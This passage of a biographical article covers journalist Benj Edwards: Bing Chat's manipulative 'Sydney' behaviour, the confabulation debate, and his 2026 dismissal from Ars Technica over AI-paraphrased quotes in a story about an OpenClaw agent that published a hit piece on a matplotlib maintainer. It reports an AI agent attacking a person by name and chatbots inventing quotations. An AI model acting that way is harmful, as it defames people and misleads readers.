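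On 16 February Edwards wrote on Twitter that it was "deeply unethical to give a superhuman liar the authority of a $1 trillion company." He later deleted the post, but Willison had saved the text. B&T's *Microsoft Hits The Brakes On Bing AI Chatbot* reported that Microsoft then limited the number of turns in a chat, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model.

Edwards and Willison looked back at the episode in a live Ars Technica broadcast, "Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI," on 19 November 2024. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024) includes a timeline and a forum post from 23 November 2022, in which a user in India complained that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. "Sydney" was Microsoft's internal name for Bing Chat. At least one member of the public had therefore encountered the problem in an unannounced preview, a week before ChatGPT came out and more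 than two months before the press did.

### "Confabulation"

Seven weeks after the Bing Chat story, Edwards argued for replacing the word "hallucinations," researchers' usual term for a language model's plausible but false statements. He had used the verb himself in 2020, in quotation marks, for neural networks that generate images. Ars Technica's *Why ChatGPT and Bing Chat are so good at making things up* (2023) objected that the term makes the software sound human and that companies could use it to blame the model for faults that are their own responsibility.

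The article proposed the word "confabulation," which in psychology describes the brain convincingly filling a gap in someone's memory, with no intention to deceive. Its examples from chatbots included books that don't exist, fake legal citations and a false report that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Invented quotations, a similar fault, later ended Edwards's time at Ars Technica. The article called the new word "similarly imperfect" but said the public needed some metaphor for a technology this new.

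A passage that Willison quoted shows how the gap-filling works. Given "Mary had a," GPT-3 usually continues with "little lamb," because that phrase appears so often in its training text. If the sentence begins with "In the hospital," the likely continuation becomes "baby" or "series of tests." The model chooses words that fit the context, whether or not they state a fact. The example also shows a weakness in the confabulation metaphor, because a person who confabulates has a memory that normally works and sometimes fails, while the model produces true and false sentences in the same way.

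Edwards's website says that he "popularly coined" the term "confabulation," but others had used it before him, including in computing. Doctors had long used it for patients with brain damage, and *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) cites a 1998 description of it as "honest lying." In neural network research, the word already meant a stable pattern of activity that did not match anything the network had learned, and the computer scientist Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who died in 2019, was known for a "confabulation theory."

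He has a better claim to have helped spread the word "confabulation." Pantsar and Fabry's *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (2024) cites him first in its list of people who use the word for chatbots. *Confabulation* (2024) calls it a preferred alternative in public discussion of AI. That paper's reasons are close to his, including that the word doesn't imply a model has sensory experiences, but it cites other writers from 2023 when explaining them. Several people were evidently making the same case at about the same time.

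The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry reject "confabulating," along with "hallucinating" and "bullshitting" (speaking with indifference to the truth). In their view, a metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can match the parts of one to the parts of the other, or because the thing used for comparison is itself unclear. Confabulation is open to the last objection, since researchers still disagree about what causes it in people. They also point out that a chatbot's false statement usually isn't a malfunction. The system is designed to find patterns that give good answers most of the time, so some answers will be wrong.

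They ask what anyone would lose by giving up mental metaphors altogether. Most readers probably wouldn't lose much. Edwards's headline used "making things up" instead, though even that phrase suggests there is somebody who makes them up.

Researchers may yet use Edwards's word, "confabulation," more narrowly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) keeps "hallucination" for the whole class of errors and divides it in two. A confabulation is an error that no change at the time of asking can fix, for instance because the training data lacked the fact. A "semantic illusion" is a wrong answer given even though the knowledge is there. It is named after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's. Edwards's gap-filling describes the first kind well but not the second.

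### Other views, 2023 to 2025

He still feared for the historical record in June 2023, when Futurism covered his purchase of a printed encyclopedia under the headline "Guy Buys Physical Encyclopedia Set to Prepare for Information Doomsday." The headline is a joke, but the purchase fits his 2020 article, since nobody can secretly alter a printed set.

He saw value in the technology. In the 2020 article he had opposed a ban on deepfake tools because the tools would also help artists, and in 2023 he worried that too many safeguards would take the charm out of Bing Chat. In July 2024 he wrote that language models could help people carry ideas from one field to another. He expected humans to make the resulting breakthroughs, and thought the models worked best when translating information the user supplied. Later that month he argued that standard benchmarks were a poor guide to what a model was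 like to use. He preferred Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote, and called the approach "vibemarking."

These remarks survive on Willison's blog, which has 17 posts tagged with Edwards's name. Willison thought highly of Edwards's reporting and called his account of Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI in November 2023 the best summary available. Willison was also a regular source for Edwards's articles and had helped review the one on confabulation, so he was praising a collaborator.

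In December 2024 Edwards wrote again about Brian Hood, the Australian mayor. ChatGPT had begun stopping with an error whenever it was about to produce certain names, including Hood's. Several of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. OpenAI's service for programmers didn't have this problem, so the block was apparently in ChatGPT and not in the underlying model.

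By August 2025 he had settled on a clearer description of chatbots than the one in the Bing Chat article. He called language models "intelligence without agency" and proposed the Latin phrase *vox sine persona*, voice without person. He wrote that the voice came "from no one at all," not even from many people collectively.

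## Why did he leave Ars Technica, and what has he done since?

Edwards attributed a chatbot's sentences to a real person in an Ars Technica story published on 13 February 2026, six months after writing that there was no person behind a chatbot's voice. The site withdrew the story that afternoon, and by the end of the month he no longer worked there.

### The agent and the maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and helps decide which proposed changes go into its code. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun on the code-hosting site GitHub proposed a change to make matplotlib slightly faster. The account appeared to belong to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take a series of actions with tools. The agent ran on OpenClaw, new software that had made such agents easy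 to set up.

Shambaugh rejected the change because Matplotlib's maintainers want a human involved in any new code, and he had written up the task for beginners to learn from. The agent published a post on its own website that accused him by name of "gatekeeping," and linked to it in the discussion. An apology followed. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but pointed out that a person could just as easily have told it to. According to Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent's operator later contacted him anonymously and described the episode as a social experiment.

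Edwards wrote the Ars Technica story with Kyle Orland, the site's senior gaming editor. The headline said an AI agent had "published a hit piece on someone by name" after a routine rejection of its code. The story drew on Shambaugh's blog account of the attack and attributed several quotations to him. Edwards had made his name as a historian by phoning the people he wrote about, but Shambaugh wrote in a follow-up post that nobody from Ars Technica had contacted him, although he had talked to several reporters. He also wrote that the quotations "were not written by me, never existed."

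404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reprinted one of the false quotations, in which Shambaugh supposedly warns that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace." Someone in his position might say this, which is probably why it got through, but it's much blander than his real writing. In a passage that Willison copied from the blog, Shambaugh wrote that "an AI attempted to bully its way into your software."

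### Pulled within two hours

The story was online for an hour and 42 minutes. MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026) reproduces the retraction notice, which lists publication at 2:40 pm Eastern time and removal at 4:22 pm. A Hacker News reader remembered Shambaugh pointing out the error in a comment beneath the story.

TheWrap reported instead that the story came down two days later, almost certainly confusing the removal date with the date of the editor's note. 404 Media also put the removal on that Friday. A reader of Shambaugh's blog copied out a message from a longtime Ars Technica staff member saying that the site had pulled the story and, since it was Friday afternoon, probably couldn't explain before Monday. Between the removal and the editor's note, the story's address led to an error page.

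On Sunday, 15 February, Ken Fisher, Ars Technica's editor-in-chief, wrote that the story contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. He apologized to readers and said the site had also apologized to Shambaugh. The site allowed AI-generated material only if it was clearly labeled and used for demonstration, he wrote, and "that rule is not optional." A review of recent work had found no other problems. Fisher didn't name anyone on the staff or explain how the quotations got into the story.

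MediaPost thought this honorable. Others objected that the site had deleted the story and its readers' comments when it could have left the text up and marked what was wrong. In a third post, Shambaugh said he had asked Ars Technica to restore the text and state the exact reason for the retraction, because the notice said only that the story "did not meet our standards" and some people had already concluded that the agent's attack on him never happened. He still saw the apologies, and the more than 1,300 comments under Fisher's note, as an example of accountability working. Readers knew whom to be angry with, whereas nobody could yet trace the agent to its owner.

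### What Edwards said had happened

Edwards gave his version of events on Bluesky soon after Fisher's note appeared, and said management had told him not to comment until they did. He described working from bed with a fever and very little sleep, and TheWrap reported that he had COVID.

He had a draft from Thursday and was adding material from Shambaugh's new blog post. He tried using an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, to extract "relevant verbatim source material" and list it for his outline. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* quotes his explanation that the tool refused to process the post because of content policy restrictions, since the post described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. At some point in that exchange he ended up with ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's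 words, which went into his notes as if it were a direct quotation.

*Ars Technica's AI-Fabricated Quotes* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces Edwards's admission that, while sick and rushing to finish, he himself failed to check the quotations in his notes against the blog before putting them in the draft.

Edwards said that the article's text was "human-written by us" and that Orland had "no role in this error." Orland said he had always followed the site's rule on AI material "to the best of my knowledge." Daring Fireball's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Benj Edwards* (2026) quotes part of Edwards's statement, in which he says he asked his boss to pull the story that Friday because he was too sick to fix it. He called the mistake "no one's fault but my own." He also acknowledged the irony of an AI reporter being caught out by AI "hallucination," a word he had spent 2023 trying to replace with "confabulation."

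Only parts of this have outside support. Before Edwards spoke, Shambaugh had guessed at a different cause. His blog blocks AI agents (he had tried to turn the block off and couldn't work out how), so he supposed that a chatbot had failed to read the page and made up quotations instead. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* repeated the theory. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* then combined it with Edwards's statement and reported that the blog's protection had stopped Claude, although Edwards had blamed the content policy.

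The two versions involve different mistakes. A chatbot that can't open a page will make up quotes. If Edwards pasted in the text, as he says, the block didn't matter, and ChatGPT reworded Shambaugh's real sentences. A rewording would roughly match the post's argument, so a feverish writer who had read the post could more easily mistake it for the original.

Shambaugh's later experience makes it plausible that a Claude-based tool refused to process this material. When he asked various chatbots to research his case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Commenters on his blog suggested that Claude refused for a different reason, because people had posted a string of text that makes Claude stop all over the agent's GitHub pages. But Edwards is the only source for what he typed into ChatGPT and what came back.

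### The dismissal

On 27 February, Aurich Lawson, the creative director of Ars Technica, closed the long comment thread under Fisher's note. He wrote that the site had finished its review and that "the appropriate internal steps have been taken." He promised readers a guide to how the site did and didn't use AI, and said the site did not comment on personnel decisions. By the next day, the site had changed Edwards's biography to the past tense.

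The main source for the firing is Futurism. Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, wrote that Ars Technica had "terminated" Edwards and that Futurism had confirmed this, but didn't describe how it was confirmed. Neither Ars Technica nor Condé Nast replied to her, and Edwards told her he was unable to comment. Roush (2026) relayed the story to the media trade on 3 March in *Ars Technica fires reporter for AI-fabricated quotes*. Most later accounts, including TheWrap's, credit Futurism, so they add little independent confirmation. Daring Fireball dates the firing to the end of February, which fits the change to the biography, but the exact day isn't public.

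The report is credible. Edwards's own website confirms that he left, now calling him a former Senior AI Reporter for Ars Technica with the dates 2022–2026, but it doesn't give the reason.

Ars Technica's silence annoyed some readers, who thought a site that reports other companies' failures should report its own. Others on the technology forum Hacker News replied that the site usually handled departures this way, and one listed former writers who had left without an announcement. The OECD's database of harm involving AI has an entry on the case, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), with a summary labeled "AI generated."

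### Was it a firing offense?

Jim Salter, a former Ars Technica writer, argued that even an isolated case of this kind "should be considered an immediate firing offense," in comments that a reader reposted under Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* (2026). He was mostly concerned that if the site treated fake quotations as an "oopsy," its other writers, present and future, would learn that they could get away with the same thing. He thought Edwards's career could recover from the error.

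Edwards's expertise also counted against him, because he had been explaining to the public for three years that chatbots reword text and make things up. A reporter new to chatbots might not have known this.

The opposing argument is that one person was punished for a failure with several causes. Tsai quotes a Hacker News commenter, gracelynewhouse, who compared the case to an industrial accident. The commenter said newsrooms spent a decade cutting the fact-checkers and copy editors who would have caught the mistake, then brought in AI tools that raise output without adding anyone to check it, and now "punish the individual operator." Techdirt blamed media owners for pushing half-ready AI into an overworked industry, but said AI was no excuse for skipping basic fact-checking. Tsai was less forgiving of the publications, arguing that the checking disappeared much longer ago and that many media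 brands rely on trust they haven't earned.

The point about editing is the strongest part of this case. The quotations supposedly came from a public web page, so anyone at Ars Technica could have searched that page for them in about a minute. A few lines of code could have done it automatically, as one Hacker News reader suggested. Neither of the two writers named on the story made that check, nor did any editor who may have read it. Pixel Envy asked why nobody had, and Fisher didn't explain in the note.

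The point about overwork is weaker, because nobody has produced evidence about conditions at Ars Technica. Techdirt's remarks about unrealistic schedules and poor pay concern "outlets like this" in general. Readers argued over whether the site's writers had a union contract that protected sick leave, but none of them knew its terms. Edwards wrote that he "should have taken a sick day," which suggests that he could have. There was also no obvious need to hurry, since the agent's attack was already public and other outlets were covering it.

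A similar error at the New York Times, a much larger publication, supports the industrial-accident argument. On 14 April 2026, the Times printed a quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre in an article by its Canada bureau chief. The quotation was an AI-generated summary of his views, which the AI had presented as his words. The Times corrected it on 1 May, according to a passage Tsai added to his post later that month. If such a mistake can get past the Times's editors, firing one careless reporter won't prevent the next one.

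Ars Technica could have needed better checks and still been right to fire Edwards for publishing invented quotations. Edwards had more reason than anyone to say that others shared the blame, but he chose not to.

### The newsroom policy

The guide that Lawson had promised "in the coming weeks" appeared nearly eight weeks later. TagTeam (2026), a feed service hosted at Harvard, lists a page called "Our newsroom AI policy" among the Ars Technica articles of 22 April.

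The policy has received little outside coverage. Random Chaos' *Ars Technica publishes its newsroom AI policy*, a summary on a small website, describes the central rule as a ban on using AI to generate, extract or summarize anything that Ars then attributes to a named source, whether quoted or paraphrased. Reporters can't say they have reviewed a document unless they have examined it themselves. They must tell their editors about any use of AI in their reporting and remain fully responsible for the result.

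The word "extract" matters because extraction is exactly what Edwards wanted from the Claude-based tool. The Random Chaos summary presents the policy as a formal version of rules that had applied since generative AI tools became available. Fisher's note in February, however, mentioned only a rule about publishing AI-generated material. Edwards seems to have seen extraction as different from publishing such material, since he stressed that he had used the tool to collect references and not to write the article. An outsider can't tell whether the newsroom had clearly prohibited that use before February.

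The duty to inform editors may be the more useful change, because editors who know that quotations have passed through a chatbot have a reason to check them. But the rule depends on a rushed or sick reporter remembering to tell them. The policy also permits some AI in the site's visual material as long as people direct it, and readers on Hacker News wondered what creative work without human direction would look like.

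### Apple II Agent and BX Foundry

Edwards has returned to old computers and is now combining them with AI. On 9 November 2026 he published a post about Apple II Agent on VC&G, the site's first since its twentieth anniversary a year earlier. He had begun the project in January, while still at Ars Technica, and had recently revived it.

The program lets someone type a request for software on an Apple IIe, a model from 1983. A network card sends the request to a Mac, which passes it to Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models. Claude writes the software in BASIC or in assembly, the low-level language of the machine's processor. The Mac tests it in an emulator that runs faster than a real Apple II, so Claude can make several attempts quickly. The finished software then goes back over the network directly into the Apple IIe's memory. "That part feels like magic," Edwards wrote. He has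 used the program to make solitaire games that work with a mouse and a clone of *SimCity*, and he has published its code on GitHub.

This is a much safer use of a language model than the one that lost him his job. Tsai observed in March that people can at least compile and test AI-written code, but have no easy way to see where a fact copied into a table came from. A crash in a solitaire game will show up in the emulator, and a subtler bug does the player little harm.

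Edwards keeps his other experiments on a website called BX Foundry. With AI's help, he has modified NES games to support more players, including a four-player *Super Mario Bros.*, and ported the PC game *ZZT* to the NES. He has also made an NES version of a "door game," a type of game that callers played on bulletin board systems like the one he ran as a boy. He says another project is the first NES game with a built-in language model, though he is the only source for that claim.

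On the same day, he published a guest article by Joe Hammond, an amateur programmer who spent two years reconstructing the graphics format of Prodigy, an early online service. Edwards's own post doesn't mention Ars Technica or the retraction. It ends with a search for another Apple IIe, because the one he had been using smelled of mildew.
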